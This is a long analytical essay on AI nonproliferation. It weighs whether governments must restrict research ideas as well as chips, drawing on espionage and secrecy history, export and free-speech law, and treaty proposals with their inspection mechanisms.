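The answer depends partly on how much strict security slows research, and RAND gives no figure for that. In the starting case, ending all leaks gained a laboratory four months of exclusivity. If security slowed its research by 10%, the laboratory would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, and a rival that kept advancing at full speed on its own would cancel the gain in three years and four months. A 30% slowdown would cancel it in about 13 months. With the faster leak rate suggested by Mansfield's survey, the gain is six months, and a 10% slowdown would take five years to cancel it.

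This comparison assumes the rival does not depend on the laboratory's ideas. If the rival mostly copies, slowing the laboratory also slows the rival, and strict security looks much better.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast about leaks in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Elsewhere in the same essay he was more cautious, writing that without better security in that period, the United States "may well" irreversibly supply China with the breakthroughs.

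He based this on what he had seen of security at the laboratories. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and researchers talked freely at parties in San Francisco. He described Google DeepMind as perhaps the best protected laboratory, yet it rated its security for model weights at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He wanted methods protected even sooner than weights, because laboratories were already developing the ideas that far more powerful later models would use.

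Aschenbrenner thought American secrets could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times the compute. He assumed efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x, plus further gains. At 3.2x a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years of complete secrecy and a hundredfold advantage takes four. Recent estimates put Chinese models only six or seven months behind American ones. At the same rate, a six-month lead is worth about 1.8x.

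He also argued that laboratories could protect their methods if they tried. Perhaps only dozens of people need the full details of a given breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor them closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. These firms are a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can protect a short idea. But the one he names, Jane Street, has its headquarters in New York, where employers can enforce some non-compete agreements, while California's AI companies cannot. He also concedes that more people in a laboratory need to know simple ideas, such as rewarding a model for right answers, so his argument works better for detailed recipes.

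He replies to the complaint that security would slow research by arguing that the United States is better off working at 90% speed and keeping the resulting advantage over China than working at full speed and having China steal everything at once. This argument is strong if theft is nearly total, but weaker if Chinese laboratories find most of the methods themselves, since the United States would then slow its own research and gain little exclusivity.

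The 24 months in Aschenbrenner's prediction ended in June 2026, and no publicly known case clearly fulfils the prediction. Ding's theft and the intrusion at OpenAI both happened before he made it, and neither the Claude Code leak nor the alleged distillation campaigns revealed a training recipe.

The forecast could still be right, because an unnoticed theft would not appear in the public record. Aschenbrenner also did not define a "key breakthrough" or say whether a remark at a party would count as a leak. The cautious version is even harder to score, because it applies only if security did not improve, and outsiders can't measure how much it did.

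Aschenbrenner also expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets, and the gap between the best closed and open models to widen. The gap of six or seven months is much smaller than the lead he expected. He could answer that it stayed small because the secrets leaked, as he had warned. But reinforcement learning was one of the techniques he hoped to keep from China, and DeepSeek had published its algorithm in February 2024, four months before his essays appeared, and later used it for R1.

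## What past secrecy and espionage achieved and cost

An unnoticed theft can still come to light if the thief's records become public, as happened with those of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The Stasi logged the technical information that its informants sent home from the West, and the database survived the fall of the regime largely by luck. It gives researchers a nearly complete list of what leaked, which they lack for AI.

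### East German industrial spying

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries, and East Germany relied increasingly on spies to keep up. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the Stasi database to estimate what the spying was worth. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information received from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with dates, sources and keywords. Half the informants supplied no more than four pieces each, while one man at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

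West German authorities exposed very few of East Germany's spies at the time. An estimate of the scale of the spying based on court cases in 1985 would have been far too low. AI theft may be much rarer, but the East German files are a good reason not to infer that from the small number of known cases.

Glitz and Meyersson assigned the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors. For each sector they measured total factor productivity, which is the output that labour and capital do not explain, and took the gap between West and East on a logarithmic scale. Their main estimate is

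change in the gap over three years = −0.049 × (information received in the previous three years ÷ sector output) + other terms

If a sector received one standard deviation more information, its gap shrank by 6.9 percentage points, after controlling for the gap's initial size, differences in patenting, and anything specific to a sector or a year.

The Stasi might have sent its spies to sectors that were going to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson studied what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, often presumably because they had retired or lost their jobs. The effect of information estimated this way was more than twice their original estimate, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also found that, overall, the spying did not predict productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never saw the stolen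 material.

The published version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), concludes that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) restates this as productivity about 15% higher with spying, and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 version implied a difference of about 6%. The estimate is imprecise, since it more than doubled between versions, but both versions find that East Germany gained economically from the spying.

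A few items seem to have produced most of the gain. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they graded as "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson estimated by far the largest effect for these items and detected none for items of average value. Items graded as poor also appeared to help, so either the grades or the estimates are unreliable. Spying worked best where East Germany was already close behind. The estimated effect was −0.39 in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps and −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, in the quarter with the largest.

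The Stasi's main target was electronics and computing, where it collected about 100,000 items. West German productivity in that sector still rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate, using a simulation, that it would have been 6.6 times in 1989 without the spying. In 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered both within two years, but East Germany never managed to mass-produce the chip.

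Spying also seems to have weakened East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, judged the whole programme a failure because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that research needs. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) describes similar problems in the Soviet Union, where stolen technology often led to dead ends.

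The study's main weakness is that its data are coarse. It covers 16 broad sectors, relies on productivity figures that a statistician reconstructed from the records of a planned economy, and uses patents as a stand-in for research spending. It can't show what any particular stolen method was worth.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The atomic bomb, by contrast, is a single case that historians know in great detail. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, and the device was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Two physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had separately given the Soviets the design. Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee and communist, and Ted Hall was a 19-year-old Harvard graduate who thought an American monopoly would be dangerous. Having two sources helped reassure Soviet officials that the design was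 not a trick.

Los Alamos had reorganised itself around this design in the summer of 1944. Fuchs handed over a detailed description in June 1945, less than a year later and a month before the test. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate in *Spies* (2009) that Soviet spies took a total of about 10,000 pages from the American project.

David Holloway reports in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, spying shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four. He also stresses that the Soviet Union had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry before the war. This expertise allowed Soviet scientists to use the stolen material, and would have allowed them to succeed without it.

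Michael Gordin doubts that the spying saved any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he describes how laboriously Soviet scientists checked the stolen data, and concludes that the data certainly reduced their uncertainty. Checking a design seems easier than inventing one, so the spying probably saved some time. But the Soviets were also short of plutonium. Their first production reactor started only in mid-1948, three years after Fuchs delivered the design, and designing the bomb faster would not have produced plutonium any sooner. Holloway's estimate that spying saved two or three years is an expert's judgement that cannot be tested directly.

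Some of the information the Soviet Union used was public. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its atomic bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, believed the report left out the details that mattered. His critics thought a general outline would save a rival a lot of time, and Gordin considers them more right than Groves. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for new staff.

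The case also shows how leaked ideas can weaken controls on materials. Britain and the United States had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviet Union would have made a simple uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but it was good enough for breeding plutonium. A plutonium bomb needs a much more difficult design, which Fuchs and Hall supplied, and this weakened the control on ore. A leaked training method could weaken a limit on chips in the same way.

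Alex Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that security at the Manhattan Project kept the bomb secret from the Axis powers and from most American politicians, and failed against the Soviet Union. Fewer than one in a thousand employees spied, but they included people near the centre of the work. The project also needed nearly every good physicist it could find, including some with communist sympathies.

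### Secret patents in the Second World War

Governments have tried to keep ordinary industrial ideas secret, as well as bombs. Under a law of July 1940, the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret. The office then stopped examining the application, the applicant could not appeal, and disclosing the invention could bring up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the war, covering about one in 25 applications. In the category that included radar, the share of applications covered reached between a quarter and a third.

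A secrecy order needed the support of only one of the four reviewing agencies, but all four had to agree to lift it, and getting their agreement took two to six months. An official wrote at the time that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. In November 1945 the government cancelled nearly all the orders at once.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that cancellation to measure the effects of the secrecy. Officials had picked the more important inventions, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would mislead. Gross instead compared patents from different years of the war, since an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He also checked his results against patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He excluded the atomic bomb patents, most of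 which stayed secret.

He tested whether the secrecy had worked by counting how often 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war turned up in other patents and in books. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped and stayed high. The secrecy orders and other wartime security apparently kept the inventions out of print while the orders lasted.

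Gross's results are good evidence that a government can stop publication, but they are not evidence about espionage, because a spy's report to Moscow would not appear among the books that Gross searched. A rival can still obtain secrets that are kept out of print. Julius Rosenberg's Soviet handler said that Rosenberg delivered a complete proximity fuze, one of the best-guarded American weapons secrets after the atomic bomb, at the end of 1944.

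Gross found three kinds of cost:

- **Later invention.** Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so a few years of follow-up work went missing but the ideas were not lost for good.
- **The companies' own research.** Companies with a high share of secret patents were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts.
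- **Use.** Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the catalogues that Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, issued in 1944 and 1946. About 10% of comparable terms from other patents did. By 1949 the difference had gone.

Companies that stopped patenting may have kept inventing without disclosing the results. Gross thinks this is not the whole explanation, because otherwise large companies would have reacted more than small ones. Later citations did not fall for government research contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. That suggests secrecy does less harm when the people most likely to build on an idea are allowed to see it.

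### Science divided after 1914

Patent secrecy withheld selected inventions, whereas the First World War cut off whole communities of scientists from one another. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or held them for one side only. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former partners.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the damage using lists of the world's university scientists and the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of references to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85% relative to references to research from home. References to the enemy's pre-war work showed no such drop, so scientists seem to have been unaware of the new research rather than unwilling to cite the enemy.

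Fields that had depended heavily on foreign research can be compared with fields that had depended on it less. Before the First World War, American biochemists relied heavily on leading research from abroad, while American biologists relied mostly on leading American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on foreign research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

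Dependence on the top 1% of foreign papers reduced scientists' output at least twice as much as dependence on the top 3%. The drop in the number of papers was 5 to 15 times as large for scientists of above-average productivity as for the others.

The main reason to doubt the result is that war disrupts research in many other ways. The result held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for separate changes in each camp and each field, and when they dropped the chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the affected scientists had not died in unusual numbers. But the study can't separate the effect of losing papers from the effect of losing visits, letters and conferences, since all of them stopped together.

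For a nonproliferation regime, the 30% drop is partly a success, because the purpose is to slow the other side down. But the success is modest, since the scientists who were cut off still did most of the work they would have done. Scientists in both camps also lost access to each other's work. A country that blocks exchange with a rival gives up the rival's best work, which matters for AI because American researchers now use Chinese training methods.

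*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, looks for similar effects from recent tension between the United States and China. Using career and publication records, they found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6%. Scientists in China cited American work less, but their average productivity did not fall. So far, the measurable harm to output has fallen on researchers in the United States, although American policy is meant to slow China. The study's design is reasonable, but growth in China's own research could also explain why its scientists cite American work less.

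### Know-how that papers leave out

Some knowledge does not spread easily even when nobody restricts it. In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. None succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one, and help from someone who only understood the theory was not enough.

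One obstacle was the length of the lead between the capacitor and the electrode. A long lead could stop the laser from working, but a circuit diagram shows only that the lead exists. At first, even experienced builders did not realise that its length mattered. Visitors pick up this kind of knowledge by copying what is on the bench.

Collins later described a longer delay. A team in Moscow had measured how little energy sapphire loses when it vibrates, and Western laboratories spent about 20 years failing to reproduce the measurement. A group in Glasgow succeeded at the end of the 1990s, after members of the two teams had worked together.

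Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers at the American weapons laboratories explained to them that theory and computer models did not settle whether a new design would work. The designers also needed judgement, which newcomers took years to learn from older colleagues and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons, a later one would have to partly reinvent them, even with all the documents.

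They also point out that later nuclear programmes generally took longer than the first one, even though everyone knew by then that a bomb was possible. Los Alamos took a little over two years from its opening to the first test. Britain had sent scientists to work there, but American law ended the cooperation, and Britain then took almost six years from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its own first test. But the American project had far more money, and much of the time in any programme goes into producing uranium or plutonium, so the dates are weak evidence about design skill.

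An American experiment suggests, by contrast, that able people can make up for a good deal of missing experience if they have time. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In about three years they designed an implosion bomb, the harder type, and the laboratory considered the design credible. Nobody built it, so the experiment does not show how they would have coped with the workshop problems that defeated the laser builders.

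Collins's evidence comes from a small number of laboratories, and it shows only that they had failed by the time he visited. Some might eventually have found the problem with the wire, so his evidence better supports the claim that unwritten knowledge delays laboratories trying to copy a method than the claim that it stops them.

### How long secrets held, and at what price

| Case | How well the secret held | Research lost |
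|---|---|---|
| East German spying | Informants sent thousands of items a year | Lower patenting by the thief; no measure for the victim |
| Atomic bomb | The design leaked within a year; the monopoly lasted four | No estimate |
| Wartime patents | Out of print for up to five years; unknown against spies | Several years of follow-up work, and some companies left the field |
| Science after 1914 | References to the other camp's new work fell about 85% | About 30% of output for those most dependent on it |
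| TEA laser | The published method was not enough without personal contact | None from secrecy, since nobody imposed any |

Governments have had more success at stopping publication than at stopping spies. A world war and the threat of prison helped the patent orders prevent publication for years, but Soviet and East German intelligence still got much of what they looked for. The Soviet Union also needed plutonium, however, and East Germany needed chip factories, and these took much longer to get than the documents.

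The harms are harder to compare because studies of espionage measure what the thief gained, studies of secrecy measure what research lost, and no historical study measures both on the same scale for the same technology. Ending leaks might gain an AI laboratory a few months. A research loss as large as the 30% loss after 1914 would cancel that gain in little more than a year. But the earlier loss followed an almost complete break with half the scientific world, so withholding a few selected methods should do less harm.

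### Where AI differs

The laser builders had to rebuild equipment to discover an unwritten detail. Code leaves out much less, so a stolen training script should be easier to use than a stolen laser diagram or the chip documents East Germany obtained.

Published descriptions without code are closer to Collins's case. DeepSeek's first paper left out the clipping limit, which mattered to the DAPO team much as the length of the wire did to Collins's scientists. But the team soon overcame the problem because it could change one setting, train again and look at the score, and quick experiments like these shorten the time that tacit knowledge protects a method.

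They shorten it less at the frontier. A mistake in a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months is expensive, and few people have made such mistakes and learned to avoid them. The weapons designers seem a fair comparison here, because they too had few chances to test and relied on the judgement of people who had done it before. A government that wanted to protect this knowledge would have to worry more about experienced staff moving abroad than about papers.

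East Germany's experience with chips suggests that hardware can limit the usefulness of stolen ideas. But East Germany was far behind West Germany in electronics, and Glitz and Meyersson found that spying helped most where the gap was small. Chinese AI developers are about six or seven months behind American ones and have engineers who can use what they learn. Their position is closer to that of Soviet physicists in 1945, which makes theft more useful to them and independent success more likely.

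For the same reason, theft is unlikely to save them the two or three years it may have saved the Soviet bomb project. A developer half a year behind could save that much time only if it would otherwise have fallen much further back. A shorter saving is still worth a lot in AI because methods improve so quickly.

Private ownership changes the problem too. The atomic spies acted mostly out of conviction, while an AI employee is more likely to be tempted by money or a better job and would face lighter penalties if caught. AI companies also want to sell what they make. The wartime patent orders kept Du Pont's products off the market and the chemistry behind them secret, so competitors had nothing to examine, whereas OpenAI's rivals could try o1 themselves.

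A regime that copied the wartime model would have to restrict the products as well as the papers. Gross's results suggest that these restrictions would hurt small companies and those without a government customer. The leading AI developers already keep many of their methods secret and sell to governments, so they might lose little, and some could gain if smaller competitors lost access to published work.

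## Whether a nonproliferation regime must restrict ideas: law, proposals and objections

Governments that worry about the spread of AI have mostly restricted chips and left research alone. The argument that they will eventually have to restrict research too has four premises:

1. A limit on computing power keeps the people it covers from training the most dangerous models.
2. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to train such a model.
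3. The people covered by the limit will learn the better methods or find them for themselves.
4. Governments cannot keep tightening the limit fast enough to make up for the better methods.

If all four hold, the limit will stop working at some point unless governments also slow the development or spread of ideas.

### How well the premises hold

Limits on computing power constrain large training runs, which take thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But a limit on training does not stop anyone from stealing or distilling a finished model.

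Better methods reduce the computing power needed, but estimates of the yearly gain range from less than 2x to 60x. The past rate may be a poor guide to progress under a strict limit, because researchers would have fewer chips for testing ideas. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, add that good ideas may become harder to find. They also ask whether blocking access to chips would instead speed up work on algorithms. DeepSeek may be an example, since it developed its memory-saving algorithm while American rules kept it from buying the best chips.

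Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. The paper presenting it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A steady threefold gain each year would give governments time to notice that a limit was failing, but a jump of that size might not.

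Whether methods will reach the people covered by the limit depends on who they are. The ideas behind GPT-3 and o1 reached rivals within months, but those rivals already had chips, money and experienced engineers. A terrorist group can read the same papers but do much less with them. The third premise is therefore strong for a regime meant to restrain a leading competitor and weaker for one meant to stop people with few resources, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

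Governments could tighten the limit for some years before they ran into practical trouble. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Their draft still requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

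By their figures, 16 such chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, the size at which the draft bans training outright. If methods improved threefold a year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 81 days. Lowering the limit repeatedly would eventually require governments to monitor consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

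The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a fixed limit on computing power will not last, but much less reason to think it will fail by any particular date. A government that needs only a few years' delay may not have to restrict ideas.

### Alternatives to a broad ban

A government could accept that methods will spread and use the delay to prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues expect developers with the most computing power to discover dangerous capabilities first. They want governments to require those developers to evaluate the risks of proliferation and share what they find before others catch up.

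The approach suits some dangers better than others. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, whereas a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop, and people then have to agree to take it. Scher and colleagues expect at least one technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful about defence in general, but also advise governments to act early against capabilities that heavily favour attackers. If only a few capabilities do, a government could try to restrict those directly, for instance by controlling access to models that have them, and leave general training methods unrestricted.

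A regime could instead restrict only a narrow class of methods. The best candidates are methods for training one model on many small clusters in different places, since a developer could use them to avoid monitored data centres. They are easier to define than "methods that make training more efficient". But companies also want them for ordinary reasons, such as combining several data centres, and much of the work is already public. Google DeepMind researchers published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. A restriction now could slow improvements to these methods, but people would still know the ones already published.

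Officials would also have to recognise a dangerous method before it spread. A narrow rule would probably have missed both GRPO and the transformer, because neither looked dangerous when it was published. DeepSeek published GRPO openly, and the transformer's inventors presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate languages.

### What American law can reach

The United States has several ways to restrict technical information, but none of them covers most AI methods.

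| Law | What the government can restrict | What it misses in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear data, whoever produces it | Everything that is not nuclear |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Papers and trade secrets |
| Classification by executive order | Information the government owns, controls or commissions | Private research |
| Export Administration Regulations | Listed technology, including its release to foreign nationals | Published work and unlisted methods |

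The most sweeping law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Its "born secret" doctrine covers "restricted data", meaning data about making nuclear weapons and fissionable material, even if a private citizen works it out without government help. Officials then decide what people may publish. Congress would have to pass a new law to treat AI research the same way. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that courts would probably not let an agency stretch its existing powers that far, because the "major questions" doctrine requires clear authority from Congress for very important decisions.

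The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued the wartime system of secret patents, and the government has used it to issue hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography. But AI companies have little reason to patent their best methods. If a researcher posts a paper online without applying for a patent, officials have no application to put under a secrecy order.

Export law reaches further into private companies. When an American company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, which is why lawyers call it a deemed export. The company has to ask three questions:

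1. Do the regulations cover the information at all? They exclude published information. They also exclude the results of *fundamental research*, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national security reasons.
2. Does the control list require a licence for this technology and this country?
3. Is the employee a permanent resident or a protected refugee? If so, the rule does not apply.

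An American chip company may need a licence before it shows certain manufacturing techniques to an employee who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. But an AI laboratory can usually share its secret training recipe with the same engineer without a licence, because the control list has no general entry for methods of training language models.

The Commerce Department could add such a control. In November 2018 it asked the public which emerging technologies it should control, and its list included neural networks, reinforcement learning and language processing. Few controls on AI followed. In January 2020 the department began requiring licences for one narrow type of software, which trains a neural network to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images.

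Even a broad new entry would leave a large gap, because a company could free its own method from control by publishing it. Export law can help a laboratory keep a method secret, but in its present form it can't stop the laboratory from publishing it.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export rules issued in January 2025, came closest to controlling AI know-how. Besides restricting chips, it required licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

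Officials kept the exemption for published material, so anyone could still release open weights. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. This was sensible, because withholding a model achieves little when a better one is free to download. But the control would cover fewer models each time a developer anywhere released a stronger open model. The new entry covered only weights, so a company could have discussed its training methods abroad as freely as before.

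On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 covers access to chips. Training methods remain as lightly controlled as they were before the framework.

### Free speech

A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Mark and Scher think a court would treat an order not to publish AI research as a *prior restraint*, a ban on speech imposed before anyone has spoken. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

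In 1979 a federal judge decided that the government had met a standard of this kind. A magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never had access to classified documents and pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that his article contained restricted data, and the judge forbade the magazine to print it. About six months later a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article.

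No higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the case gives only weak support to a ban on AI research. Mark and Scher also point out that the judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas in 2025 they saw no comparable demonstration for AI. Proving "immediate" damage would be even harder for a typical training method than for a dangerous model, because somebody has to combine the method with chips and data before it can hurt anyone.

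The outcome also suggests that restrictions on ideas are hard to enforce. Morland's work was a kind of independent rediscovery, and the court order could not stop another writer from doing much the same.

Computer code raises the further question of whether it counts as speech, because it both explains an idea to people and makes a machine do something. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. The State Department classed encryption as a munition and told him he needed a licence to publish the program. He sued, and a district court ruled that source code, the version people read and write, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the regional appeals court agreed. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did, and the case set no binding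 precedent.

Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government has more legal room to restrict weights than the methods used to make them. They add that courts may give less protection to a company's commercial research than to academic work.

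The government has two easier options than a general ban on publishing. It can require secrecy by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review, and AI researchers on government contracts could sign similar agreements. The government can also forbid people to help particular recipients. In 2010 the court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving conflicts. A rule against teaching AI methods to a named foreign organisation would be closer to that ban than to the order against *The Progressive*, but it would not stop the organisation from downloading published papers.

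### China's export controls

China's export controls explicitly cover some AI know-how. In August 2020 China added several AI technologies, including speech and text analysis and personalised content recommendation, to its catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. President Trump was then trying to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business, and the additions gave Beijing a say in any sale.

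The catalogue is part of a set of rules on trade, investment, patent transfers and technical cooperation. A separate export control law, in force since December 2020, covers technical data. It applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items to foreigners, much like the American rule on deemed exports.

China's rules control AI methods more directly than those of the United States, but Chinese laboratories have continued to publish valuable methods, and American researchers have adopted them. The controls seem mainly to let officials block business deals. Officials could apply them more strictly if they came to see open publication as helping American companies.

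### What the proposals would forbid

Early proposals focused on chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for instance, contained a draft global moratorium on dangerous AI development that drew on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. Later writers have paid more attention to ideas but disagree about what to do with them.

| Proposal | Research it would restrict | Who would decide | How they would find breaches |
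|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | Perhaps the publication of high-risk methods | Governments and AI developers | Left for further study |
| Scher and colleagues | Methods that make general AI much stronger or cheaper, scattered training, and better AI chips | An international technical body, under a council that starts with the US and China | Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers and checks on training code |
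| Hendrycks and colleagues | None by ban, but states would help keep sensitive research secret | Each state | Espionage and inspections |

Barnett and Scher present a list of research questions rather than a worked-out policy. They suspect that people have neglected the security of algorithmic secrets even more than the security of model weights. They ask what downsides secrecy would have and what anyone could do about a secret that is already out, but answer neither question.

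The draft agreement goes much further, requiring each country to ban certain research and punish people who did it. Nobody could fund, teach or publish that research. The technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under supervision, and could move the boundary as the field changed. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues describe research bans as "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep this one narrow, but they concede that it may have to be fairly broad within AI. They also acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government is now willing to sign such an agreement.

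Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and because neither side could check the other's secret work. They aim their nonproliferation measures at terrorists and small hostile states. They would restrain a rival superpower by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A country that came too close to a decisive lead could expect others to disrupt its data centres. They note that algorithms are intangible while chips are physical, and they put most of their effort into tracking chips.

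Too much secrecy would undermine this plan, because a country can sabotage a dangerous project only if it detects the project in time. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting in foreign spies. The strictest security measures RAND describes, which are meant to defeat the best-funded states, would weaken the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

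Governments have not adopted restrictions like those in MIRI's draft. According to press reports, the voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The same month, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue with a channel for discussing incidents. The reported terms of both contain no limits on research methods.

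### How inspectors would look for banned research

An obvious objection to these bans is that inspectors can count missiles and chips but not ideas. Scher tries to answer it with a list of 28 mechanisms, most of which involve looking for traces that research leaves in people, code and machines.

If a laboratory has declared its work to inspectors, an automated reviewer could read all its code and report only whether it had found something forbidden, so the inspectors would not learn the laboratory's legitimate secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the reviewer was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Inspectors could also work full time inside the laboratory, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's have done at American power plants since 1978.

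Another check applies to the use of an idea rather than its discovery. Before a large training run on a monitored cluster, the developer would submit its code, and inspectors would look for methods that were not already known or approved. A secret team might invent a better method unnoticed, but it could not use that method on the world's largest computers without exposing itself. This seems to me the most practical check, because it restricts ideas by controlling chips. It fails if the team also has a secret data centre, and Scher considers such data centres the most difficult problem for the whole scheme.

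Small experiments are also hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so researchers could have developed those innovations on hardware that inspectors would not check. The gap is less serious for methods that their inventors can confirm only in large training runs.

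Watching people is more promising while few people have the necessary skill. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and believe that a few hundred of them are critical to progress. Governments could interview these people regularly and pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A secret project would presumably recruit people inspectors were not watching.

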